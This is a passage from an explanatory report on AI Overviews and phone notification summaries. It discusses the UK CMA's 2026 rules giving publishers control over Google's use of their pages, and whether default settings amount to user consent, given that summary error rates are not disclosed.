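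### British publishers can refuse, but readers can't

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) treated AI Overviews as a market power problem. In October 2025 it designated Google as a firm with "strategic market status" in search, which allows the CMA to impose rules of conduct. On 3 June 2026 it imposed a rule on Google's use of publishers' pages. The CMA found that, until then, publishers had too little choice over whether Google's AI products also used the pages they supplied for search.

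The CMA's *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026) gives publishers control over the use of their pages for training, including later fine-tuning, and for grounding. In grounding, the system retrieves a page and gives its text to the model while the model writes an answer. Publishers must be able to withhold a single page or a whole section of a site from grounding in search. Google must not rank a publisher lower in ordinary search results for refusing.

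According to the CMA's *Google search publisher conduct requirement* (2026), Google must also explain how it uses publishers' content, give publishers figures on how people engage with it, and take reasonable steps to attribute it clearly and accurately. The CMA decided not to require a special complaints procedure for faulty attribution. It will instead rely on Google's compliance reports and its own powers to demand evidence.

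PPC Land's *UK regulator forces Google to give publishers AI opt out rights today* reports that Google expected to launch part of the controls in June 2026 and needed nine months for control over individual pages, which would mean March 2027. MediaCat UK's *Study* reports that many UK publishers have already blocked their content from AI Overviews. Google plans to extend the controls worldwide after testing them in Britain.

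A publisher's refusal protects its content but does not protect the reader. If a newspaper withholds its report on a resignation, Google can still write an overview of the resignation from other pages. Those pages may be worse, and if careful publishers withdraw, overviews may rely more on Facebook posts and travel blogs. The CMA, however, expects a benefit, because publishers with more bargaining power may be able to afford better journalism. Both effects are plausible and could occur together.

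Withholding its pages would not have helped the Munich publisher either, because the false claims did not come from its website. Doing so might have made matters worse by removing the source most likely to show that the publisher was a different company.

The CMA intends the attribution rule partly to help readers test whether an answer is true. Better links would make that easier for the few who try. They would not help much on the health questions in the HealthBench audit, where overviews that agreed with their sources were no more accurate than the rest. The rule also applies only to Google, so it gives the BBC no control over what an iPhone does to BBC alerts.

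### Settings, defaults and consent

Apple and Google let phone owners turn off AI summaries, and iPhone owners can do this for individual apps. The sender of a message has no such control, so in 2025 the BBC could only ask Apple not to bring news summaries back.

A default applies when a person does nothing, while consent requires them to know what they are accepting and choose it. A feature that starts switched off, as Google's Pixel summaries did, gives better evidence of consent than one that starts switched on, because the owner has to act to get it. But the owner may have wanted a different feature. People who turned on Apple Intelligence for its writing tools, for example, used to get its summaries too.

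Apple's 2025 set-up screen, which had a separate choice and warning for news apps, came closer to consent. An owner who read the warning and continued had accepted a risk that Apple had described without saying how large it was.

Google decides on each search whether to show an AI Overview, and people's continued use of the search engine is poor evidence that they agree to it. People can hardly consent to a feature whose absence they don't notice, and few people in Agarwal and Sen's experiment noticed that their overviews were gone.

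The phone's owner also cannot consent for anyone else. Neither the friend whose message the phone garbles nor the politician it wrongly reports as arrested ever saw the set-up screen.

Owners would also find it easier to choose if they knew how often the summaries were wrong. Google says it shows overviews when it has "high confidence" in their quality, but gives no number. Connor quotes Google as saying, in response to the Munich ruling, that it invests heavily so that the "vast majority" of overviews are accurate. A vast majority could mean the 91% that Oumi measured, or 99.9%. Apple's user guide for iOS 27 explains how to turn summaries on but gives no error rate.
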